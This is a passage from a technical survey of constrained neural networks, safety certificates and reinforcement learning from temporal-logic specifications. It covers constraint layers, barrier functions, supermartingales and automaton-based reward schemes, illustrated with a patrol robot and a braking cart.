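where max applies to each entry separately. A† = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A, which converts an excess over the limits into a shift of the output. If y already meets every constraint, there is no excess and the layer changes nothing.

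Suppose two motors share a power supply, so their power levels must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. Then A is the single row (1, 1) and b is 1. A raw output of (0.9, 0.5) exceeds the limit by 0.4. Since AAᵀ is 2, A† is (0.5, 0.5), and the layer subtracts 0.2 from each entry. The result is (0.7, 0.3), which sums to 1. This works for any raw output, so the constraint holds at every stage of training and afterwards, even if training goes badly.

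Min and Azizan prove that a layer like this does not make the network less capable. Ordinary networks are universal approximators, meaning that with enough neurons they can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. With the layer added, they can still do this for any continuous function that obeys the constraints. In the motor example, this is because the layer moves a raw output to the nearest permitted point, which never increases its distance from a permitted target. A raw network within 0.01 of the target everywhere therefore stays within 0.01 after correction. The theorem is about which functions the network can represent, and training may still fail to find a good one.

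*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) sets out the formula's conditions. Every input must have at least one permitted output, and A must have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs, although each row can carry both a lower and an upper limit.

Even the motor example fails the rank condition if power levels must also be non-negative, because the constraints then have three rows for two outputs, and the inverse in the formula no longer exists. The general pseudoinverse always exists, but substituting it turns (0.9, 0.5) into about (0.77, 0.37), which adds up to 1.13 and is still over the limit.

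Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove this condition. Their layer goes through every subset of constraints that is no larger than the number of outputs. For each subset, it computes a point where those constraints hold with equality, and it discards the point if it violates any other constraint. It returns the remaining point nearest to the raw output. The three motor constraints have six such subsets, and the nearest permitted point is again (0.7, 0.3). Where a subset leaves some freedom, as on the line y₁ + y₂ = 1, a second trained network can move the point along that line. Zhao and colleagues prove that the output always meets the constraints and that the network remains a universal approximator.

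The number of subsets grows quickly, reaching 616,665 for twenty constraints on ten outputs. A reduced version of the method still examines 184,776. In one experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. CAffNet met every constraint, whereas HardNet, used outside its rank condition, violated nearly all the equalities by small amounts. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for the test set, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for HardNet and about 26 seconds for a conventional solver.

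Other exact layers handle curved constraints. *SOC-Net* (2026) covers second-order-cone constraints, such as a limit on the length of a force vector. Its correction preserves universal approximation if the rank of the constraint matrix is the same for every input, though it may multiply the approximation error by a constant. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) maps the whole output space one-to-one onto the interior of the permitted set, so it needs no correction step that checks which constraints an output violates.

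### When the constraint holds only approximately

For general nonlinear constraints, there is usually no formula that gives a permitted point in one step. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each constraint with its linear approximation at the current output, corrects the output, and repeats. For example, if the constraint is y² ≤ 1 and the raw output is 2, the successive outputs are 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003 without the damping that the method adds to each step. They approach 1 but never reach it, so the constraint is still violated after any finite number of steps.

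Damping makes each step smaller and lets an output move slightly towards the boundary of a constraint it already meets. If it cannot do this, the corrections can stall before the output reaches the permitted set. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks towards zero at an exponential rate if the constraints are smooth enough, the damping is strong enough, and the total violation has a nonzero slope wherever it is above zero. Enough steps then bring the violation below any chosen tolerance.

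They tested the method on a wheeled robot that plans ten moves around an obstacle, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The layer made 500 corrections to each output. Over 100 starting positions, the largest remaining violation was 0.058 for the robot's equations of motion and 0.006 for the obstacle constraint, which set a lower bound of 1. The objective being minimised was on average 1.4 per cent higher than with a conventional solver. A competing method, DC3, satisfied the equations of motion exactly, but its objective was 13.6 per cent higher and it violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066.

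A tolerance may be harmless if the designer can add a margin, for instance by requiring 1.01 where 1 would be enough. To choose the margin, the designer needs a bound on the remaining violation, which the theorem provides only if the problem's smoothness constants are known. "Hard constraint" can therefore describe two different guarantees, and only the exact layers ensure that every output lies in the permitted set.

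### Why single outputs do not settle a whole run

For example, a cart is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and a controller outputs its acceleration. A constraint layer keeps this output between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. At full braking, the cart needs v²/2, or 2 metres, to stop. If it is 1 metre from the wall, every output the layer permits leads to a crash.

The layer has to keep the cart out of such states. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. For the cart, the states whose distance d to the wall is at least v²/2 form such a set (ignoring the small effect of acting in discrete steps). If the cart starts in the set and each action keeps it there, it never hits the wall. A classical shield computes its safe states by the same reasoning, but on a finite model.

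In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) build this condition into a network. They assume piecewise affine dynamics, which means the state space divides into flat-sided regions, each with a linear rule of motion plus a constant. They compute exactly which pairs of state and action lead back into the invariant set. For a given state, the safe actions form a union of polyhedra, or flat-sided shapes. The union may have gaps, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not through the middle. A small trained classifier predicts which shape is nearest to the network's raw output, and an optimisation program finds the nearest point in that shape. If the classifier is wrong, the action may be worse than necessary but is still safe.

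In their first experiment, Chung and Kousik trained networks to imitate a given controller for a double integrator, which, like the cart, has a position, a speed and a chosen acceleration. Training without constraints gave an imitation error of 8 × 10⁻⁶, but the network often left the safe set. An earlier repair method made the network safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and had an error of 0.3. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the imitated controller is unsafe in places.

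Finding the invariant set is usually harder than staying inside it, and Chung and Kousik say this is why their method and similar ones remain limited to simple systems. They also tested sets learned by a neural network. On two verified sets, none of the simulated runs from 3,000 starting points violated a constraint within ten steps. On an unverified set, 0.667 per cent of runs violated the safety constraints, and in 0.167 per cent the layer found no action that stayed inside the set. The layer needs a backup policy for that case.

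### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes an invariant set by a single number for each state. It is a function h that is non-negative on the set and negative outside it, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. A common condition is

dh/dt ≥ −h

so h may fall quickly while it is large but may not fall at all once it reaches zero. The state then never leaves the set.

For the cart, h = d − v²/2 works. With acceleration u towards the wall, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u), so the condition becomes u ≤ h/v − 1. At 4 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, h is 2 and u can be at most 0, so the cart may coast but not speed up. At 2 metres and the same speed, h is 0 and the cart must brake fully. The condition is linear in u, so a constraint layer like HardNet's can enforce it at every moment.

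Zhao and colleagues used such conditions to steer a simulated wheeled robot past three obstacles. CAffNet violated no constraints and got close to the goal, while both HardNet and a network trained with penalties collided. On a combined measure of distance from the goal and control effort, where lower is better, CAffNet's average was nearly twice that of the other two. When the researchers added the layer's correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. This supports training with the layer, although the safety guarantee doesn't depend on doing so. The barrier argument depends on continuous control, so a robot that updates its action every tenth of a second needs some safety margin.

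### Bounding the probability of failure

With random disturbances, a controller often cannot keep the state in a safe set with certainty. A reach-avoid supermartingale instead bounds the probability that the system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe state. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a function V over the states with four properties:

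- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal and the unsafe states, V falls in expectation as the system moves.

The probability of reaching the goal safely is then at least 1 − 1/β. If the system had a probability q of entering an unsafe state, the expected value of V would be at least qβ. This expected value starts at 1 or less and never rises, so q is at most 1/β. For 95 per cent safety, V must be at least 20 in the unsafe states. The steady fall in the expected value also rules out the system wandering for ever without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state.

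Suppose the patrol robot starts three cells from c in a straight corridor, with its goal at the far end. Each move takes it one cell away from c with probability 0.9 and one cell towards c with probability 0.1. Let V equal 1 at the start, triple with each cell towards c, and fall to a third with each cell away. The expected value of V after a move is 0.9 × V/3 + 0.1 × 3V = 0.6V, so it falls as required. V is 27 at c, which proves that the robot enters c with probability at most 1/27, about 3.7 per cent. The true probability is at most 1/729. A valid certificate can therefore give a very loose bound, and a failed search for one doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

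### A learner that proposes and a verifier that objects

For realistic systems, nobody can write V down by hand. Researchers often represent it as a neural network and find it in a loop:

1. A learner trains V, and sometimes the controller too, to meet the conditions on a sample of states.
2. A verifier checks the conditions over all states, using a logic solver or bounds on the network's values over small regions.
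3. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the learner adds this counterexample to its sample and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the loop ends with a valid certificate.

The learner needs no guarantee of its own. A poor learner wastes time, but it cannot get a false certificate past a sound verifier.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, studied when such loops end. In their setting, a learner looks for a program that satisfies a specification, and an oracle answers its queries, often with counterexamples. The loop always ends if there are finitely many candidate programs, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many. An oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't help, because the learner can find the same classes of programs from arbitrary counterexamples.

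Even a finite search can be slow. Jha and Seshia prove that the number of counterexamples needed in the worst case is at least the teaching dimension of the class of programs, which is the number of labelled examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest program in the class. If a floor has N cells and at most one is forbidden, a teacher has to show all N cells to establish that none is forbidden, so the teaching dimension is N.

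Neural certificates have real-valued weights, so the guarantee for finite classes helps them little. Correcting a certificate at one state can break a condition elsewhere, which Chung and Kousik call a "whac-a-mole" problem. A verifier that relies on approximate bounds can also raise false alarms. Chung and Kousik's loop for learning invariant sets checks each suspected counterexample exactly and, if it is false, improves the verifier's approximation instead of retraining the learned set. On a double integrator, this took 113 iterations, compared with 444 for an earlier method, and the verified set was three times as large. They still cannot guarantee that the loop succeeds, and its exact checks scale poorly with system dimension.

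### Putting the verifier into the training

Kong and colleagues avoid alternating between learner and verifier for systems governed by stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous motion with continuous random noise. They divide the state space into cells and compute bounds on V, and on its expected rate of change, over each whole cell. The training loss is the sum of the worst possible violations in each cell. If it reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no further check is necessary. The method splits cells that still show violations into smaller ones and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

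If a given network meets the conditions strictly, its loss tends to zero as the cells shrink. Training may still not find such a network, so the program stops when it reaches a computing limit. It then outputs "UNSAT", which normally means that no solution exists but here means only that the program found none.

The table gives average times for certifying fixed controllers on a pendulum and on geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise grows with the state. The method based on cells uses a target probability of 95 per cent. The earlier method, by Grigory Neustroev and colleagues, trains V and then verifies it. The method in the last column uses a million sampled states instead of cells.

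| System | Earlier method | Bounds over cells | Number of cells | Sampled states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 129 s | 423 s | 9,227 | 30 s |
| Brownian, 2 dimensions | 54 s | 14 s | 607 | 92 s |
| Brownian, 3 dimensions | out of memory | 11 min | 7,319 | 93 s |
| Brownian, 4 dimensions | not run | 71 min | 61,228 | 31 s |
| Brownian, 5 dimensions | not run | 32 h | 342,208 | 31 s |
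| Brownian, 10 dimensions | not run | not run | – | 94 s |

The cell method handles more dimensions than the earlier one, but going from four dimensions to five multiplied its running time by 27. It can also train the controller and the certificate together. Joint training took about five minutes for a pendulum and 23 hours for a three-dimensional model of the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft that has to move from near-hover to forward flight. All four systems in this experiment received certificates for 95 per cent, and every simulated run succeeded.

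Sampling is fast because it checks the conditions only at random states and then adjusts only the last layer of V. It gives a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except on a small share of the state space, which was at most 0.013 per cent for the ten-dimensional system. The guarantee limits the volume of this exceptional region, but not how often the system visits it. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013 per cent of the volume of a larger cube is about 41 per cent as wide. The reported success probability of 99.9994 per cent holds only if the conditions are also true inside the exceptional region, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge.

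### Certificates for temporal logic

A certificate that a system reaches a goal safely is not enough for the patrol formula, which requires the system to visit a and b infinitely often. Researchers have therefore extended supermartingales to omega-regular properties, a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes every LTL formula.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses Streett supermartingales, which an earlier group including Alessandro Abate introduced. The method combines the system with an automaton that tracks the formula. The automaton supplies pairs of state sets (A, B), and a run satisfies the formula if, for every pair, it visits B infinitely often whenever it visits A infinitely often. The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function W. In states that are in A but not B, W falls in expectation by at least a fixed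 amount. In states outside both sets, it doesn't rise in expectation, and in B it may rise to any value. Because W is non-negative, it can't keep falling forever, so with probability 1 a run that keeps visiting A also keeps returning to B.

For G F b, A contains every state and B contains those in which the robot is at b. If the robot follows a fixed patrol, W can be the expected number of moves until it next reaches b. Until the robot reaches b, each move reduces W by 1 on average, even if the wheels sometimes spin. W then rises again for the next round.

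Such a certificate covers only formulas that hold with probability 1. It does not apply if the robot has to cross the wet shortcut once, with a 1 per cent risk of sliding into c. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the first certificate that proves an arbitrary omega-regular property holds with at least a stated probability. Its running example is a random walk that drifts to the left and has to visit the negative numbers infinitely often, but stops forever if it passes 100. Because the walk has a small chance of passing 100, the property cannot be proved to hold with probability 1.

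Henzinger and colleagues find certificates automatically by fixing a polynomial form for the functions and using a solver to find the coefficients. The system and the controller must also be described by polynomials, and the experiments cover random walks. Abate and colleagues suggest obtaining certificates from RL, which already estimates a value function V, the expected discounted reward from each state under a policy. For a suitable reward, they prove that if a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and reaches the rewarded states within a bounded expected time, then 1/(1 − γ) − V is a Streett supermartingale, where γ is the discount factor. For G F b, this reward is 1 whenever the robot is at b. A learner could then train a policy as usual and check whether its value function provides a valid proof.

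So far the evidence comes from a small grid world in which Abate and colleagues computed the value functions by solving equations rather than learning them. Approximation errors may be a serious obstacle. If the robot needs up to 200 moves on average to reach b and γ is 0.99, their theorem guarantees a fall of only about 0.0014 per move in a function whose values can approach 100. A neural network with slightly larger errors could fail the check even if its policy is correct.

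### What the proof assumes about the system

All these proofs use a model of how the system moves. If the cart's brakes have worn and can slow it by only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A controller certified for the original brakes may not brake fully until the cart is 2 metres from the wall, and the cart will then hit the wall even though the proof contains no mistake.

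Bae and colleagues handle unknown dynamics by learning a model from data, together with an observer (a component that estimates the state from sensor readings) and a certificate for the observer. They adapt HardNet's correction to enforce the certificate's main inequality during training, so the certificate holds for the learned model. For the real system, they must assume that the learned model is sufficiently accurate, and they prove only that the estimates come close to the true state, within a distance that depends on the model's errors.

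## The case for making the formula the reinforcement learning objective

Shields and certificates rely on a model of how the system moves, whether an engineer writes it or a program learns it from data. An agent in an unknown environment may have only its own experience. For that setting, many researchers propose using the formula as the learning objective. A program derives rewards from the formula, and a standard RL algorithm then looks for the policy most likely to satisfy it.

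The patrol robot shows why hand-written rewards are risky. Suppose a designer gives the robot 1 point for every step at a or b and deducts 100 for entering c. The robot gets the most points by driving to a and staying there forever, which violates G F b. Rewarding only arrivals doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can keep stepping off a and back on. The designer has to reward visits to a and b only when they alternate, so the reward must depend on the robot's history. Longer formulas require keeping track of more history. An automatic translation does this for every formula, and researchers need to prove the translation correct only once.

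Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, add an argument about efficiency. Earlier methods estimated the transition probabilities and then computed a policy from the estimates. Their method, logically-constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), is model-free, meaning it learns the value of each action without estimating those probabilities. They report that LCRL needed about a tenth as many iterations as earlier approaches in the cases where they could compare them.

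### From the formula to a policy with memory

A program such as Rabinizer 4 translates the formula into an automaton. Three states are enough for the patrol formula, and the table gives the next state for each label the robot can read.

| Current state | At a | At b | At c | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a | Waiting for b | Waiting for a | Failed | Waiting for a |
| Waiting for b | Waiting for b | Waiting for a | Failed | Waiting for b |
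| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The move from "waiting for b" to "waiting for a" completes a round, and it is the automaton's only accepting transition. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Here the run must complete infinitely many rounds, each with a visit to a and a visit to b. It must also never visit c, because a visit to c sends the automaton to "failed", which it never leaves.

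The product MDP combines the automaton with the floor. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of a cell and an automaton state, so 100 cells and three automaton states make 300 product states. If u is the robot's action, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is

T(s, u, s′) if the label of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the robot is next to b and waiting for b, and one move in ten fails because its wheels spin. A move towards b leads to (b, waiting for a) with probability 0.9 and leaves the pair unchanged with probability 0.1.

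The product gives the robot the memory it needs to patrol. Each cell in the corridor between a and b appears once with "waiting for a" and once with "waiting for b", so a rule that assigns one action to each product state can send the robot in opposite directions from the same cell. On the real floor, this rule is a policy with finite memory. The robot updates the automaton after each step and looks up the action for the current cell and automaton state. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that the program never has to build all the product states in advance, because the latest label is enough to update the automaton.

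A program that knew the transition probabilities could find the best policy by searching the product for accepting end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. The highest satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. For the patrol, one such component consists of the states and moves that let the robot keep circling by dry routes. A learner can't run this search because it doesn't know which transitions are possible. It needs a reward that leads it to such a component by trial and error, and the obvious candidate is a reward on accepting transitions.

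An algorithm such as Q-learning then keeps an estimate for each action in each product state. The learner has complete knowledge of only the automaton part of the product, and Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, use this knowledge to learn more from each move. When the robot goes from one cell to the next, their program computes the automaton's next state from each possible current state, so for the patrol, one move would update three estimates instead of one.

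### Formulas that need a guess

F G a requires the robot to stay on a for ever from some step onwards. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy this formula. Suppose one did. If the robot stays on a from the start, the automaton must eventually take an accepting transition. Suppose the robot then leaves a for one step and returns. If it now stayed for ever, the run would satisfy the formula, so the automaton must eventually take another accepting transition. The robot can then leave again. Repeating this for ever produces a run with infinitely many accepting transitions in which the robot leaves a infinitely often. The automaton would accept this run, even though the run violates F G a.

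A nondeterministic automaton avoids the contradiction by offering a choice. It starts in a state "not settled", which has no accepting transitions. At any step it may jump to "settled", which amounts to guessing that the robot will never leave a again. In "settled", every step on a is accepting and any step off a leads to "failed". A run satisfies F G a exactly if jumping at some step leads to acceptance.

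This is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). It has two parts, and a run that enters the second never returns to the first. The second part contains all the accepting transitions and is deterministic, meaning that from any state, each label leads to at most one next state. In the version RL methods commonly use, the first part is also deterministic, except for the jumps into the second. LDBAs can express every LTL formula.

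In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action, called an ε-action, that changes the automaton state without moving the robot, so the policy must learn when to jump. For F G a, the robot should drive to a, jump, and wait. If it jumps on the way, the next label is not a and the automaton fails. The robot then gets no reward for the rest of the episode, even if it reaches a and stays there for ever. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that such mistimed jumps don't change the best achievable result. Another policy produces the same path with a jump at the right moment, and the learner can try it in a later episode.

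### Which automata are good for MDPs

The policy must choose each jump without knowing the future, and with some automata it cannot choose well. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but requires a correct guess of each symbol before it arrives. If a fair coin produces the symbols, the true satisfaction probability is 1. But a policy guesses n symbols in a row correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of an accepting run in the product is 0.

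An automaton is good-for-MDPs if no such gap can occur, meaning that in every finite MDP the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) explains the same idea as a game against nature, in which the automaton's choices never stop the player from doing as well as possible. An automaton without this property can only make the product underestimate the satisfaction probability, because every accepting run in the product satisfies the formula.

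Deterministic automata are good for MDPs, and so are the LDBAs that the usual translations produce, but not every limit-deterministic automaton is. Suppose the formula is X a ∨ X b, and the robot's first move takes it to a or b with equal probability. A limit-deterministic automaton can force the policy to choose between the states "expects a" and "expects b" before the robot moves. Every run satisfies the formula, but the policy picks the right state only half of the time.

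Even a suitable LDBA can make learning slow. The number of possible jumps in the LDBA can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton it is built from, and a wrong jump cannot be undone. This hardly affects a model checker, which works backwards from the accepting transitions, but a learner has to try the jumps one by one. Hahn and colleagues therefore construct "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs, offer at most two next states for each label, and are usually not limit-deterministic. Their experiments indicate that learning benefits from automata that offer fewer chances to make wrong choices or allow the policy to correct them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also starts from good-for-MDPs Büchi automata and covers tasks that never end.

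### Why the first Rabin rewards failed

Before RL researchers adopted LDBAs, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived rewards from deterministic Rabin automata. These can express every LTL formula without guessing because their acceptance condition is richer. A Rabin automaton accepts a run if, for at least one of its pairs (G, B) of state sets, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. One pair is enough for the formula F G a, with the run visiting G whenever a holds and B whenever it does not.

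Sadigh and colleagues gave a positive reward in G and a negative one in B. They ran a separate optimisation for each pair and checked which policies satisfied the formula. One example used the patrol formula on a five-by-five grid with unreliable moves. The automaton had one pair, the product had 150 states, and they report that learning converged to a satisfying policy in 600 trials of 200 steps. In their theorem, they claim that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy does too, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

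Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, disproved this with an example of a robot on a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner, the two adjacent cells are goals, and the opposite corner is forbidden. At each step the robot either rests or moves to one of the two cells next to it, chosen at random. The formula requires the robot to eventually stay in one goal forever and never enter the forbidden corner. Moving once and then always resting satisfies the formula with probability 1.

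The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal, so each optimisation rewards only one of them. If the robot happens to reach the other goal, the best policy for that reward makes it move on, either back to the start or into the forbidden corner. Let x be the probability that the robot ends at the rewarded goal, and suppose each move leads to either neighbour with probability 1/2. Then x = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · x, so x = 2/3. Both optimisations produce a policy that fails one time in three. The original proof assumes that the same pair accounts for acceptance wherever a run settles, but here the right pair depends on chance.

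A plain reward can also fail when there is only one pair, because it rewards how often accepting transitions occur. A policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps earns an average of 0.1 per step. Another policy might, with probability 0.5, take one at every step, and otherwise never take one. It earns an average of 0.5 per step but violates the formula half of the time.

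Rabin automata remain useful when the agent faces an opponent who could exploit an early guess. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) combines all the Rabin pairs by adding the index of the current pair to the state, which increases the number of states only linearly. It also proves a convergence theorem for these stochastic games.

### Three ways to reward accepting transitions

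#### LCRL: pay for what is still missing

LCRL uses an LDBA that may have several accepting sets, and an accepted run must visit all of them infinitely often. For the patrol, these could be the steps at a and the steps at b. The learner keeps a list, called the accepting frontier, of the sets the robot still has to visit. Entering a listed set earns a reward and removes that set from the list. When the robot visits the last set on the list, the learner refills the list with all the others. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting at a, where it can earn another reward only after visiting b.

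Hasanbeig and colleagues state two theorems for finite MDPs, both of which require a suitable discount factor. The first is that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability above zero, Q-learning with this reward finds such a policy in the limit. The second, which is stronger, is that a policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The proof of the stronger theorem treats expected reward as the satisfaction probability multiplied by a factor that is the same for every policy, but with an ordinary discount factor, a faster patrol earns more. Suppose the robot can gamble once, at the start. With probability 0.9 it gets a shortcut and patrols in 12-step rounds, and otherwise it breaks down. If it declines, it is certain to patrol in 24-step rounds. With a discount factor close to 1, the gamble earns about 1.8 times as much, although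 it lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.9. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention that the learner could discount only at rewarded steps, which would remove the advantage of speed. Shao and Kwiatkowska class LCRL among methods with empirical support but no optimality guarantee, and in one of their experiments it failed to converge to the best policy.

The policy also needs information about what is on the frontier. Not every patrol automaton's current state determines this, although Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that theirs always does. An automaton that records only "at a", "at b", "elsewhere" and "failed" is in the same state throughout the corridor, whichever cell comes next, so the policy has the original memory problem again.

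If no policy satisfies the formula, LCRL converges to one that reaches as many accepting sets as possible. Such a policy may be of limited use. For example, if a wall cuts off b, the robot earns a single reward at a and nothing afterwards, so it then has no incentive to avoid c.

#### Hahn and colleagues: end the run at random

Hahn and colleagues reward the agent at most once per run. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the run ends this way. With ζ = 0.99, a robot that patrols forever gets the reward with probability 1, whether its rounds take 24 steps or 240. A robot that completes ten rounds and then stays at a forever gets it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. With ζ = 0.999, this falls to about 1 per cent.

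Their theorem holds for a finite MDP and a suitable LDBA. There is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) · f < δ

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into a set of states that it never leaves, and δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 50 and δ is 0.01, ζ must be above 0.9998. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

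In practice, a low ζ can still mislead the learner. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, the agent chose once between a chain of states with accepting transitions throughout, which ended in a region without any, and a second chain whose only accepting transitions were in its final region, where they recur forever. With a low ζ, nearly every run on the first chain ended with a reward before reaching that chain's final region, and after 20,000 episodes Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values. It chose the second chain once ζ was close enough to 1. On 21 small models, with 3 to 122 states, a model checker confirmed the probabilities the method had learned.

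#### Bozkurt and colleagues: use two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues replace the random ending with a guaranteed reward of 1 − γ_B at each accepting state. They multiply later rewards by γ_B at those states and by a second factor, γ, everywhere else. If γ were exactly 1, the expected return would equal the probability of receiving the reward in the random-ending scheme with ζ = γ_B.

Keeping γ below 1 prevents Q-learning from getting stuck on wrong estimates. Suppose there is no discounting and every estimate starts at 1. If the robot moves back and forth between two unrewarded cells, each update replaces an estimate of 1 with another 1, so the estimates never reflect that this movement earns nothing. With discounting, these estimates shrink, and only the correct values are stable.

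For a finite MDP, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of each state under a fixed policy approaches that policy's satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1, provided that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) goes to 0.

So γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does. They also prove that once γ is above some threshold, the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability.

Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. When the patrol robot completes its first round, an endless patrol in 24-step rounds is worth 0.98, and one in 240-step rounds is worth 0.81. A patrol that stops permanently after ten 24-step rounds is worth only 0.10. If the discount factor were 0.99 at every step, the slower endless patrol would be worth 0.011 and the abandoned one 0.042, so learning would favour the policy that violates the formula.

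In one test, the formula required a robot on a 20-cell floor to settle permanently on a or on b without ever entering c. One move in five went sideways, and the shortest route carried a 20 per cent risk of entering c. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that satisfied the formula with probability 1.

### Choosing the parameters

These theorems guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't compute the thresholds. Shao and Kwiatkowska try to close this gap with a more general version of the scheme with two discount factors. Their program counts the accepting states visited so far and may raise the reward as the count grows, up to a limit U. They show that it is sufficient to choose

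U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D).

C is the expected number of accepting states a run visits before it settles into states where it can no longer succeed. D is the expected number of non-accepting states it visits before it settles into states where it succeeds, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting states once it has settled there.

These quantities are unknown too, so Shao and Kwiatkowska propose the number of states divided by the minimum transition probability as an upper bound for C and D. This bound can fail, for example in a row of five states where the first is accepting and the last is a dead end. Each step moves forward with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the first state. Reaching the dead end takes four forward moves in a row, so a run visits the first state 10,000 times on average before it fails, while the proposed bound is 50.

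Poor parameters can change which policy the agent learns. Shao and Kwiatkowska used the model checker PRISM to compute the exact satisfaction probability of their learned policies. In one test environment, some accepting states were easy to reach but led to a dead end. Learning converged to the best policy with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but not when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9. A smaller U or a larger γ did no harm.

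### A correct objective and an unfinished policy

These methods make the objective correct by construction. In the schemes that use a random ending or two discount factors, the best policy for the reward is also a best policy for the formula, provided that the MDP is finite, the labels are accurate, the automaton is good for MDPs and the parameters are beyond their thresholds. This guarantee covers only the probability of satisfying the formula, so a robot that needs 2,400 steps for each round scores as well as one that needs 24. Speed requires a separate objective.

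The guarantee for the learned policy is only asymptotic. If the engineers stop training after a million steps, the robot may still use the wet shortcut. Convergence also requires violations during training, because Q-learning has to try every action in every product state repeatedly. For the patrol robot, this includes driving into c from each neighbouring cell.

To show that a particular trained robot will stay out of c, its builders have to stop training, freeze the policy and verify it. Shao and Kwiatkowska could do this with PRISM because they knew the transition probabilities of their test environments. On a floor where those probabilities are unknown, the builders would first need a model of them, which this approach was meant to avoid.

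## The case for optimising performance subject to the formula

A policy with the highest satisfaction probability may still waste time and energy, and the patrol robot's owner has to pay for electricity and replacement wheels. Most tasks have a cost or reward of this kind. Many researchers therefore use the formula to restrict the set of allowed policies, then choose the one with the lowest cost or highest reward from that set.

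Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, show how a single cost can go wrong when it has to express both the formula and the performance objective. A computer must send packets safely over one of two routes. On route A, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On route B, a hacker steals the packets with probability p, and otherwise they arrive untouched. "Always safe" has probability 0 on route A and 1 − p on route B, so route B is better. Suppose the designer instead gives the state "received" a recurring cost R and the state "stolen" a recurring cost S, and minimises the long-run average. Route A has an average cost of R and route B has pS + (1 − p)R. Route B's is lower only if S is less than R, so the designer would have to give theft a lower cost than delivery. A cost could avoid this if the state also recorded that someone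 had read the packet, and an automaton built from the formula adds that record.

### Three ways to combine a formula with a cost

Designers can define the best policy in at least three ways:

- Maximal probability: choose the cheapest policy among those with the highest satisfaction probability.
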